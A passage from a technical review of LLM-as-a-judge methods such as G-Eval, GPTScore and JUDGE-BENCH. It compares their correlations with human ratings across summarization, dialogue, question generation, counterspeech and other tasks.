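| None | analysis, then rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

The first two rows differ only in the evaluation steps. Auto-CoT raised the correlation for coherence, consistency and relevance and lowered it for fluency. All four differences were statistically significant. But the result for fluency depends on which coefficient is used, because its sample-level Kendall's τ rose from 0.177 to 0.203.

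The gain of 0.106 for coherence is much larger than GPT-4's 0.018. Chiang and Lee remark that the generated steps often just paraphrase the instructions and criteria, but the coherence steps also state that 1 is the lowest rating and 5 the highest. The definition gives the scale only as "1-5". ChatGPT would presumably guess the direction correctly most of the time, but a few reversed ratings among the 20 could substantially distort an average. The steps for consistency and relevance don't state the direction, and their gains were smaller. If stating the direction explains part of the coherence gain, adding one sentence about the scale could provide some of the benefit of auto-CoT.

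On Topical-Chat, auto-CoT made no significant difference to naturalness, coherence or engagingness. Its effect on groundedness, which is whether a response uses a supplied fact, depended on how the responses were grouped to compute the correlation. The dataset-level correlation fell from 0.358 to 0.311, which Chiang and Lee call a drastic decrease, but the sample-level correlation for the same ratings rose from 0.666 to 0.685.

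They also added the steps to the prompt that asks for a rating and then an explanation. Auto-CoT raised the correlation on three of the four dialogue aspects, by 0.030 to 0.046, and lowered it by 0.025 on groundedness. They conclude that auto-CoT is "not particularly useful", which seems a little harsh. It would be fairer to call its effect small and unpredictable.

### Recalculating the GPT-4 results

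Chiang and Lee could not reproduce G-Eval's published GPT-4 results. They didn't need to run GPT-4 to try, since Liu and colleagues had released its answers along with their code. The only remaining step was to calculate the correlations, but the results were "quite different" from the paper's. The sample-level Kendall correlations show where:

| Aspect | May 2023 preprint | Recalculated from released answers |
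|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.457 | 0.463 |
| Consistency | 0.425 | 0.419 |
| Fluency | 0.378 | 0.457 |
| Relevance | 0.433 | 0.409 |

The recalculated values for coherence and consistency are close to the published ones, and the value for relevance is somewhat lower. Gaps of this size could come from details such as how a program extracts a number from each answer. Only fluency differs substantially, and its recalculated value is higher. The failure to reproduce the numbers therefore doesn't suggest that GPT-4's agreement with the raters was spurious.

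Chiang and Lee's recalculation casts doubt on the fluency ablation in the G-Eval preprint. They report that the released fluency answers came from a prompt without auto-CoT, while those for the other aspects came from prompts with it. From the released fluency answers they calculated a τ of 0.457, but the preprint gives 0.334 for fluency without auto-CoT. Either the released answers come from a different run, or one of the figures is wrong. Across the other aspects, auto-CoT raises GPT-4's Spearman correlation by an average of only 0.014.

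The released fluency prompt also failed to match the scale and criteria used by SummEval's raters. It asked for a rating from 1 to 3, whereas they had used 1 to 5. Either difference can change the correlation with their ratings. Chiang and Lee found that the mismatch substantially lowered Pearson's r when ChatGPT analyzed the summary before rating it, perhaps because it then followed the written criteria more closely. For their own tests, they wrote a new fluency prompt with the raters' scale and definition.

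The December 2023 version of the G-Eval paper reports a higher fluency figure, a change in the same direction as the recalculation and the closest thing to a correction.

Liu and colleagues had released only the SummEval prompts, so Chiang and Lee could not fully reproduce the Topical-Chat evaluation. They had to write their own prompts from the instructions for human raters, so differences from the published dialogue results could come from the wording.

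### Averaging ratings and weighting by probability

Later experiments support the probability-weighted score more clearly than they support auto-CoT. Some of the evidence is indirect. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 and then to 0.3, G-Eval's average Pearson correlation on SummEval fell from 0.39 to 0.32 and then to 0.29. A low temperature makes the sampled answers more alike, so their average approaches a single whole number. The drop is what one would expect if the less likely ratings contain useful information, though Chiang and Lee take it as a sign that G-Eval isn't robust.

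They also changed the number of answers sampled per text, from 20 at temperature 1 to five at the lower temperatures. They state that the number hardly matters once there are at least five, and a rough calculation supports this. If the random variation in a single answer is as large as the real variation between texts, going from 20 answers to five would lower a correlation of 0.45 to about 0.42. The coherence correlation fell further, to 0.394 and 0.356, so the smaller samples probably account for only part of the change.

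Adding a persona to the prompt also lowered G-Eval's correlations. The average was 0.29 with the persona of a careful, paid human evaluator and 0.28 with that of a helpful and honest assistant, again with five answers per text. Neither persona adds any information about the summaries, so this sensitivity is a practical problem for anyone who puts a standard preamble in a judge prompt.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested averaging more directly. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rate answers to BIGGEN-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, each with its own hand-written criteria. They compared greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token, with taking the majority, median or mean of five sampled ratings. The mean correlated best with human ratings in all 12 combinations of judge model and prompt, and its correlation was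 0.020 to 0.073 higher than that of greedy decoding.

When GPT-4o gave only a score, with criteria and a reference answer in the prompt, the correlation was 0.636 for greedy decoding, 0.643 for the majority vote of five answers and 0.664 for their mean. The majority vote has to be a whole number, so most of the mean's gain over greedy decoding came from allowing intermediate scores, such as 4.4 when two of the five answers are 5 and the rest are 4. The mean's lead of 0.021 over the majority vote is close to the gain from using probabilities in G-Eval's own ablation, although the task and judge model were different.

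Token probabilities can replace repeated sampling. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rate 96,800 journal articles on a scale from 1* to 4*, based on their titles and abstracts. The articles came from the UK's 2021 national assessment of university research. They calculated a renormalized probability-weighted score for each article.

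In 24 of the 34 fields, weighting the scores by their probabilities gave the highest correlation of the five scoring methods compared. Those 24 fields contain 98% of the articles. Taking the most likely score from the same prompt did worse than the older standard prompt, so the improvement came from the probabilities, not the new wording. But the gain was slight, and weighting was the best method in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields.

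The assessors' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Thelwall and Yang compared the model's scores with the average for each university department. These averages are good enough to compare scoring methods across a huge sample, but not to determine how often the model was right about individual articles.

Asking the model to state the percentage chance of each score did much worse. In the health and life sciences, more than half the responses gave the same list of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. When the model scored the articles that had received that list, it chose 3* more than 90% of the time. Token probabilities matched the model's actual choices much better, but a single request to a commercial model can still give a slightly noisy score. In five identical requests about one article, the probability of 4* ranged from 8% to 18%.

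Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate 1,416 European companies' reports on their emissions targets in *Judging It, Washing It*. They had no human ratings, so they tested whether the scores separated the 147 companies on an "A-List" of climate leaders from the rest. They measured the separation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (complete separation). Weighting by token probabilities raised the statistic from 0.39 to 0.44.

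Some of that gain may be automatic, because whole-number scores from 1 to 5 allow only four cutoffs between high and low scores, while finer scores allow many more. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, barely changed (0.180 to 0.184), as one would expect when most of the weighted scores were close to whole numbers.

### Explanations before and after the rating

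The findings on written explanations are harder to reconcile. In the SummEval results with ChatGPT, asking for an explanation made a far bigger difference than auto-CoT. For coherence, prompts without evaluation steps reached 0.344 with score-only output, 0.557 with a rating followed by an explanation, and 0.635 with an analysis followed by a rating. Adding auto-CoT to the score-only prompt, which gives G-Eval's own format, raised the figure from 0.344 to 0.450.

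An analysis written before the rating can plausibly improve it, but an explanation written afterward comes too late to do so. Chiang and Lee suggest that when a model has to justify its rating, it tends to choose one that is easier to justify, and that such ratings are closer to human ratings.

In the free-answer format, ChatGPT mostly answered with a bare number, as it did in the score-only format, but the correlations were higher on every aspect except relevance. Chiang and Lee conclude that what the model is allowed to write matters more than what it actually writes. A simpler possible explanation is that the free-answer prompt contains more information. For coherence, it includes a question about how well the summary's sentences fit together and a statement that 1 is the lowest rating, both of which are missing from the score-only ending.

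The dialogue results are less consistent than the paper's conclusion implies, and some look like copying errors. In the October 2023 preprint, the dataset-level and sample-level tables for Topical-Chat have identical numbers for analysis followed by rating, although they should differ, as the other rows do. In the sample-level table, a rating followed by an explanation beat score-only output on naturalness (0.621 against 0.431) and groundedness (0.771 against 0.666), but did slightly worse on coherence and engagingness. The abstract of the published version, *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (2023), still describes the improvement from explanations as consistent.

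With GPT-4o, Yamauchi and colleagues found almost no benefit from reasoning when the prompt was detailed. Their results are especially useful because they varied the prompt, the reasoning and the averaging separately:

| Prompt contains | Greedy, score only | Greedy, with reasoning | Mean of five, score only | Mean of five, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
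| Criteria only | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Reasoning helped only when the criteria were missing. With a reference answer but no criteria, it added 0.064 to a single greedy rating and only 0.021 to the mean of five, so averaging can partly replace reasoning. The pattern with ChatGPT is similar. A rating followed by an explanation beat G-Eval's format by 0.11 on average at temperature 1, and by 0.19 at temperature 0.3, where there is less variation to average over.

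The prompts may explain much of the disagreement. BIGGEN-Bench's criteria describe what deserves each score from 1 to 5. G-Eval's coherence definition describes a good summary but doesn't explain how a 2 differs from a 4, so the model has to infer more. A model may not need all five descriptions, since Yamauchi and colleagues got their highest correlation by describing only scores 1 and 5. The judge model probably matters too. GPT-4o is much stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023 and may need less guidance. Running the five ChatGPT prompts on a newer model, with the same summaries and the same averaging, would help separate these explanations.

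Averaging can't fully explain the difference, because ChatGPT's score-only ratings were also means of 20 answers at temperature 1 but did much worse than ratings with explanations.

In the climate study, explanations made numerical ratings worse. When Chuang and colleagues asked the model for up to 40 words of explanation before the score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic fell from 0.441 to 0.394. They took one response per report at temperature 0, so each score depended on a single explanation. If probability weighting changed the scores little once the model had written its reasons, that could account for the lower statistic, which is close to the 0.387 they got from unweighted ratings. It doesn't explain why the earth mover's distance also fell, from 0.180 to 0.135. Explanations helped slightly when the same model compared reports in pairs.

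### Reasoning models as judges of summaries

Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, gave G-Eval's SummEval prompts to several reasoning models and to similar models that answer directly. In each cell of the table, the first Kendall correlation is for the reasoning model:

| Reasoning model / direct model | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
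|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 0.381 / 0.462 | 0.565 / 0.331 | 0.157 / 0.356 | 0.303 / 0.446 | 0.351 / 0.399 |
| R1 Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 0.380 / 0.487 | 0.228 / 0.293 | 0.330 / 0.284 | 0.322 / 0.437 | 0.315 / 0.375 |
| R1 Qwen 32B / Qwen2.5 32B | 0.293 / 0.372 | 0.540 / 0.449 | 0.281 / 0.348 | 0.304 / 0.404 | 0.355 / 0.393 |
| o3-mini, high effort / GPT-4o-mini | 0.482 / 0.321 | 0.242 / 0.430 | 0.311 / 0.263 | 0.311 / 0.370 | 0.337 / 0.346 |

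The reasoning model has the lower average in every pair, though the OpenAI models are nearly level. It also does worse on relevance every time. On factual consistency, where a judge has to check a summary against the article, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen model trained on R1's output do better than their counterparts, but the other two reasoning models do worse.

The models in these pairs also differ in training, and GPT-4o-mini is only a presumed counterpart of o3-mini, so the pairs aren't true ablations. Changing o3-mini's reasoning effort is a cleaner test, since the model stays the same. Its SummEval average was 0.335 at low effort, 0.333 at medium and 0.337 at high, so extra reasoning made practically no difference. On translations, higher effort helped for two of the three language pairs, which suggests the benefit depends on the task.

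All these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer reasoning models may do better. The scoring method could also have affected the results. Larionov and colleagues describe the models as returning a score directly and don't mention probability weighting or averaging over repeated answers. If the scores were whole numbers, many would have been tied, especially for consistency, where human raters gave most SummEval summaries nearly full marks. Some of the large differences in that column could then come from how often each model gave tied scores.

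## Independent tests on other datasets and tasks

The tests so far use a handful of older datasets, mostly news summaries and chatbot conversations. Good results there may not carry over to other material, and they often didn't for earlier metrics. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of attempts to confirm that automatic metrics agree with people. Later researchers often found no correlation with human ratings, or found that it changed from one dataset to the next. They even disagreed about which version of ROUGE was best. On news summaries, one group got the best results by counting four-word sequences and the worst by counting single words. A second group did best with three-word sequences on scientific articles, and a third with single words on another dataset.

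Oliva and colleagues list G-Eval and GPTScore among the newer metrics, but they cite no study in which either failed to agree with human ratings. Most of their examples concern metrics that compare a text with a reference. For language-model judges as a group, they rely mainly on a 2024 survey, which found low to moderate correlations that varied a lot between methods, and on JUDGE-BENCH, which compared 11 models on 20 datasets. Their review is a good reason to test G-Eval and GPTScore on each new task, but not evidence that they fail.

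### GPTScore on generated questions

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *QGEval*, tested both methods on question generation, in which a system writes a question to match a given passage and answer. (The first author is Weiping Fu, not the Fu of the GPTScore paper.) They collected 15 questions for each of 200 passages, one written by a person and 14 by various models. Three postgraduate students rated all 3,000 questions from 1 to 3 on seven aspects. Agreement between the students, on the same scale as for SummEval's raters, ranged from 0.18 to 0.56 across the aspects. It rose to between 0.43 and 0.80 after they reviewed and discussed the ratings on which they differed.

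These are the Pearson correlations with the students' average ratings, apparently pooled over all the questions. "Answerability" means the passage contains an answer, and "answer consistency" means the supplied answer is correct. The RQUGE metric has a model answer the question and checks the result against the supplied answer.

| Aspect | GPTScore, given the passage | GPTScore, given a reference | BARTScore, given the passage | UniEval | RQUGE | Average human rating |
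|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.134 | 0.069 | −0.148 | 0.370 | 0.045 | 2.967 |
| Clarity | 0.104 | 0.086 | −0.035 | 0.219 | 0.092 | 2.910 |
| Conciseness | −0.052 | 0.182 | −0.511 | 0.259 | 0.126 | 2.917 |
| Relevance | 0.416 | 0.006 | 0.053 | 0.153 | 0.070 | 2.991 |
| Consistency | 0.197 | 0.054 | −0.001 | 0.156 | 0.200 | 2.930 |
| Answerability | 0.148 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.207 | 0.211 | 2.794 |
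| Answer consistency | 0.236 | 0.187 | −0.015 | 0.356 | 0.561 | 2.588 |

GPTScore did poorly overall. When given the passage, it had correlations of 0.10 to 0.24 on five of the seven aspects. With a sample this large, the true correlations are almost certainly above zero, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in the ratings. UniEval did better on five aspects. Weiping Fu and colleagues don't name the judge model they used for GPTScore, so it's hard to tell how much a stronger one would have helped.

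The results were also inconsistent across aspects. For relevance, GPTScore's 0.416 was the highest of the 15 metric versions in the study, and no other exceeded 0.153. But the students gave nearly every question full marks for relevance. The average rating was 2.991 out of 3, a total shortfall of about 28 points over 3,000 questions. A question loses at least a third of a point if any of the three students marks it down, so at most about 85 questions had less than full marks. Two of the 15 question writers account for more than half of the shortfall. GPTScore may be good at spotting the occasional irrelevant question, but this result is weak evidence of whether it can rank ordinary ones.

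Scoring against a human-written reference instead of the passage lowered the correlation for relevance to 0.006 and raised the correlation for conciseness to 0.182.

GPTScore's one negative correlation, −0.052 for conciseness, may not differ from zero. If the 3,000 questions were independent, the 95% interval would be −0.088 to −0.016, which excludes zero. But 15 questions share each passage, and many of them are similar. If they contain only as much information as 1,400 independent questions, the interval includes zero. Either way, a correlation this small makes the score useless for judging conciseness.

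But no plausible adjustment would bring BARTScore's −0.511 for conciseness near zero. Some of the poor questions begin by copying a long stretch of the passage. One repeats a sentence about a Pet Shop Boys single before asking in which month an album came out. Copied text is easy to predict from the passage, so a score based on its probability will tend to be high.

### G-Eval on generated questions

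Because of the cost, Weiping Fu and colleagues ran G-Eval on only 450 questions from 30 passages, and only for answerability. They compared it with a direct prompt to the same model and with the three metrics that had done best on that aspect:

| Method | Pearson correlation, answerability |
|---|---|
| GPTScore, given the passage | 0.187 |
| Direct prompt, GPT-3.5 | 0.195 |
| UniEval | 0.215 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.228 |
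| RQUGE | 0.250 |
| Direct prompt, GPT-4 | 0.296 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.356 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 did best, but its correlation is weak, with a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.43 if the questions are independent. Noise in the human ratings can't explain a correlation this low. The students' agreement on answerability was 0.35 before they discussed their ratings and 0.66 afterward. By the same rough formula as for Topical-Chat, a perfect measure would correlate with their average rating at about 0.79 given the first level of agreement, or 0.92 given the second.

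G-Eval with GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than RQUGE, which doesn't use a general-purpose chat model. A metric designed for one task can still be the better choice, as RQUGE's 0.561 for answer consistency also suggests.

G-Eval beat direct prompts by 0.060 with GPT-4 and 0.033 with GPT-3.5, which are small gaps for 450 questions. G-Eval as published adds both evaluation steps and probability weighting, so a comparison with a plain prompt can't separate their effects. The result is therefore weaker evidence for chain-of-thought than Weiping Fu and colleagues suggest when they take it as confirmation that the technique works.

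Williams's test is the standard way to compare two metrics' correlations with the same human ratings, and Oliva and colleagues mention a 2014 recommendation to use it. Its result depends on the correlation between the two metrics' scores, which Weiping Fu and colleagues don't report. With GPT-4, the gap between G-Eval and direct prompting is significant at the 5% level if their scores correlate at 0.8, but not if they correlate at 0.7. The smaller gap for GPT-3.5 would not be significant in either case.

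The choice of judge model can make a much larger difference than this. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) reports correlations from −0.06 to 0.63 for G-Eval's way of reading ratings, across seven models and four aspects of summaries. The lowest correlation is so close to zero that those scores were uninformative. In all 44,800 cases, the most likely token at the position where G-Eval reads the probabilities was not a rating.

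### A close relative of GPTScore on student reviews

The clearest negative result outside question generation concerns BARTScore's formula, which is nearly the same as GPTScore's. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) applied the formula with Llama-3.1-8B, a modern open-weight model, instead of BART. They tested it on about 180 student peer reviews of project proposals from a graduate machine-learning class. An instructor had graded each review A, B or C for the quality of its feedback.

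To score a review, they used each of the other reviews of the same proposal in place of a reference and averaged the results. They also tested their own metric, GEM, and a GPT-4o judge with a list of criteria:

| Method | Spearman correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, precision | −0.511 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| BARTScore, F score | −0.237 | 0.002 |
| BARTScore, recall | 0.164 | 0.036 |
| GEM, basic version | 0.300 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
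| GEM, with rewritten reviews | 0.431 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| GEM, also given the proposal's abstract | 0.479 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.537 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |

The precision score tended to be higher for reviews that the instructor considered worse. With about 180 reviews, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.61 to −0.39, so chance is not a credible explanation. The size of the effect is less certain, because a single instructor graded all the reviews using only three grades, and the reviews cover only 30 proposals.

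This wasn't a test of GPTScore itself, because the prompts didn't name an aspect and the score depended on other reviews, so it wasn't reference-free in the usual sense. But GPTScore's data-to-text and translation versions also use the probability of an output given another text, and naming the aspect made little difference to GPTScore on SummEval. Adding an instruction therefore seems unlikely to turn the −0.5 correlation here into a respectable positive one.

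GEM tests the correction that GPTScore leaves out. For another review y and the review x under evaluation, its basic version computes

log p(y | x) − log p(y),

which is how much more probable y becomes once the model has read x. The first term on its own is essentially the recall version of BARTScore. With the second term subtracted, the correlation was 0.300 instead of 0.164. The subtraction may not deserve all the credit, because BARTScore normally divides by the number of tokens and GEM's formula doesn't.

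The correlation rose further, to 0.431, when GPT-4o first rewrote all the reviews in a standard style. Giving the model an abstract of the proposal as context in both terms raised it to 0.479. The GPT-4o judge that simply rated each review still did slightly better.

### Judges of replies to hate speech

There is much more evidence on language-model judges in general, which rate texts from a prompt but don't follow G-Eval or GPTScore exactly. When these judges rate replies to hate speech, known as counterspeech or counter-narratives, the results range from very good to poor.

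Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*, got some of the best results. Their language-model judges gave 1 to 5 stars to 180 pairs of a hateful message and a reply. The replies came from DialoGPT, ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open-weight chat model. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test rated the same pairs on specificity, opposition, relatedness, toxicity and fluency. As in G-Eval, a model wrote criteria for the prompt, in this case a scoring rubric from ChatGPT. But the judges also explained their scores, and Jones and colleagues say they didn't try probability weighting.

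The table shows correlations between the average of each judge's five aspect scores and the same average for the crowd workers. BARTScore gives only one score per reply.

| Judge or metric | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 33B | 0.824 | 0.782 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4 | 0.806 | 0.710 | 0.557 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.784 | 0.671 | 0.510 |
| ChatGPT | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.481 |
| BARTScore, recall | 0.581 | 0.565 | 0.405 |

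BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore had Spearman correlations between −0.19 and −0.09 on the same pairs, far below that of even the weakest judge model.

The judges' correlations with human ratings are high partly because the replies come from three models of very different quality, and the judges can tell a weak chatbot from a strong one. DialoGPT's replies, for example, were often incoherent. When Jones and colleagues looked at each model's replies separately, most judges did worse on DialoGPT's and all of them did worse on Vicuna's, which GPT-4 often rated lower than people did. The crowd workers gave ChatGPT's replies such similar scores that Jones and colleagues consider correlations within that group uninformative. Differences in quality between chatbots probably also raised the correlations on Topical-Chat.

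Ranking whole systems is easier still. *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (2024) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between human preferences and the ranking from JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for evaluation. The Pearson correlation is 0.73 with a p-value of 0.03, which implies a comparison of only about nine systems. This is encouraging for choosing between systems but gives little information about single replies.

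In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) found much lower agreement. They tested 12 open-weight models on 1,400 human-written replies that five hate speech experts had scored for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability. They tried three prompts: the aspect's definition alone, the definition with examples, and the definition with a fixed series of evaluation questions. The third is close to G-Eval's format because the model returned only a score, but they used temperature 0 and no probability weighting.

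The highest Spearman correlation across 144 combinations of model, prompt and aspect was 0.42, from Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence.

Alali and colleagues also report Cohen's κ, which measures how much more often two raters give the same score than they would by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They used a weighted version, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. The best value was only 0.19.

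The coefficients 0.42 and 0.19 differ partly because they measure different things. Suppose experts give half the replies a 1 and the other half a 2, while a judge model gives the first half a 3 and the second half a 4. The judge ranks the replies as the experts do, so Spearman's ρ is 1. But its scores are always two points away from theirs, which is also the average gap when the scores are shuffled at random, so weighted κ is 0. Something similar may have happened here, because the experts were strict, giving 95% of the replies a 1 or a 2 for coherence and none a 5. A low κ is a serious problem for rejecting replies below a fixed score, but less so for ranking them.

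Deriving comparisons from individual scores worked better in some cases than asking a model to compare texts directly. For pairs of replies to the same message, Alali and colleagues chose the reply the model had scored higher for coherence and counted equal scores as a tie. With Qwen 2.5 72B, this gave a κ of 0.35, compared with 0.25 when the same model compared the replies directly. With Mixtral 8×7B, the figures were 0.34 and 0.07. These are selected examples, but they suggest that scoring one text at a time, as G-Eval and GPTScore do, isn't always the weaker approach.

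Agreement between judge models was a poor guide to their accuracy. In direct comparisons of coherence, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B agreed with each other with a κ of 0.76, but neither model's κ with the experts exceeded 0.21. Checking one model against the other would therefore have made its judgments seem more reliable than they were.

Several differences could explain why Jones and colleagues got much better results. They used ratings from crowd workers rather than experts, and the replies were written by three models rather than by people. GPT-4 may also be a better judge than the open models. Alali and colleagues summarize earlier work with the same expert ratings, in which GPT-4 correlated substantially better with the experts than open-weight models did. Despite the 2026 date, the newest of the 12 models is from early 2025.

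### Stories and newer models

Results for a newer model are somewhat better. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a study of training models to retell stories, compares three judges with the median of three human raters on 200 items. Selene and Prometheus are open-weight models that specialize in evaluation, and Gemini 3 Flash is a general-purpose model from Google. These are the Spearman correlations:

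| Judge model | Logical | Rational | Complete | Narrativity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 8B | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Prometheus 14B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Selene's −0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. Its p-value is 0.47, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.09. All the other correlations are significant at the 5% level. (The paper prints Selene's average as 0.25, which is what one gets by ignoring the minus sign.)

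Human raters did no better on this task than Gemini, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three raters. The average human rater's scores correlated at 0.40 with the median of the other two. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because the median of three raters is less noisy than that of two. Still, Gemini is probably about as good as one more human rater, and *Retell, Reward, Repeat* uses it as the final judge for that reason.

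### JUDGE-BENCH

The studies above differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why their results differ. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by running the same 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. They gave the models the human raters' instructions where possible, and told them to answer without explanation. The method therefore uses score-only output, without G-Eval's generated steps or weighting.

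Bavaresco and colleagues used Spearman's ρ for ratings on a scale and Cohen's κ for categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". The table shows some of the results for three of the models. The last column gives the agreement between a single human rater and the combined ratings of the group, where they could calculate it.

| Material | Coefficient | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8×22B | One human rater |
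|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | ρ | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | |
| Recipes | ρ | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| NEWSROOM summaries | ρ | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Chinese–English translation, 2020 | ρ | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Chinese–English translation, 2023 | ρ | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.19 | |
| Persona Chat dialogue | ρ | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Instruction following, natural | κ | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 | |
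| Instruction following, adversarial | κ | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | |
| QAGS factual consistency | κ | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Medical safety | κ | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 | |
| Chatbot safety (DICES-990) | κ | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0.27 |

The results vary more between datasets than between the leading models. GPT-4o's average ρ is 0.50 and Llama 3.1 70B's is 0.43, but each model's correlations range from below 0.2 to above 0.8 across datasets. Even within one task, Chinese-to-English translation, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54 on a test set from 2020 and 0.17 on one from 2023.

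On QAGS, GPT-4o agreed with the combined human ratings almost as well as a single person did, and on recipes it did better than a single person. A judge model can exceed the human figure, which Bavaresco and colleagues call an upper bound, because the group average smooths out the errors that individual raters make.

For medical safety, the κ values are so close to zero that the models' answers were no better than chance. Their correlations on Persona Chat were mostly not significant either. On DICES-990, though, all six models in the main comparison had negative values, from −0.09 to −0.24. These results aren't independent, because the models judged the same conversations, but they seem to show a real tendency to disagree with the human raters. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor results on safety partly to the models' own safety training. Many models gave explanations instead of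 choosing a permitted answer, especially on medical questions, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced these invalid answers with random ones. The human raters also agreed poorly with each other on DICES-990, where a single rater's κ with the group was only 0.27.

On average, the models' ratings correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts, which fits the contrast between the two main counterspeech studies. The models also did better on text written by people than on text written by machines, which is a problem for methods meant to rate machine output. The datasets in both comparisons also differ in other ways, so expertise and authorship may not explain the results.

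Bavaresco and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompts, examples and paraphrased instructions, but none of these consistently improved the results. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones would presumably score higher on many of the datasets, but there's less reason to expect that the variation between datasets has disappeared.

### Validating a judge on a new task

Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge model against human ratings for each task before using it. For legal summaries, for example, that would mean having people rate a sample and comparing their ratings with the G-Eval or GPTScore scores, rather than relying on the figures for news summaries.

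This takes a fair number of ratings. If the measured correlation is 0.5, a sample of 50 texts gives a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.68, which is consistent with either a poor judge or a good one. With 200 texts, the interval is about 0.39 to 0.60. The sample should also resemble the texts the judge will rate. Mixing weak and strong systems inflates the correlation, as in the counterspeech study with DialoGPT.

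Correlation alone doesn't show how many bad texts the judge misses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, for example, Li, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 caught just under half of the incoherent summaries in SummEval.

Huidrom and Belz (2025) point out in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* that people use judge models to avoid the cost of human evaluation, but still need human evaluation for each new model, task or domain to find out whether the judge is reliable.

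Human evaluations can also contradict one another. Huidrom and Belz looked at three studies that two other teams had each repeated as closely as possible. In every case, only one repetition agreed with the original. Several groups of open-weight models then rated the same outputs, and their ratings mostly agreed with the original and the repetition that matched it. For summaries of meetings, the repetition that disagreed with the original had correlations near 0 with all the other evaluations, human and automatic, while those had correlations of 0.89 or more with one another.

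Huidrom and Belz conclude that judge models can help decide which human result to trust. That seems reasonable for the meeting summaries, but some of their evidence is very weak. In another of the three cases, the evaluations compared only three systems, so even a correlation of 0.99 would have a p-value of 0.09. Using judge models to choose between human ratings is also somewhat circular if those ratings are meant to test the judge models. Still, when a developer gets a poor correlation on a new task, the human ratings might be at fault.

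### How often researchers check

In *Order in the Evaluation Court*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues surveyed papers from four major language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They had three language models extract information from 14,171 papers and a fourth verify it, then narrowed the set to 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text-generation tasks. In a sample of 110 papers, the final labels agreed with human annotators' labels 95% of the time on whether a paper used a language-model judge, and 90% of the time on whether it used human evaluation.

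Judge models spread quickly after 2023, most of all in dialogue research, where more than 40% of 2025 papers used one. They were still rare in machine translation, where 31 papers used one over the whole period.

Of the 3,334 papers, 433 used both a judge model and human evaluation, but only 254 of those (59%) explicitly compared the two.

Yang and colleagues instead emphasize that fewer than 8% of the papers make such a comparison. That figure is correct but easy to misread, because it is a share of all 3,334 papers, including those from before 2023 and others that never used a judge model. The share of papers with a judge model that check it against people would be more useful. It must be below 59%, since papers with a judge and no human evaluation can't make the comparison on their own data, but the published figures don't show how far below.

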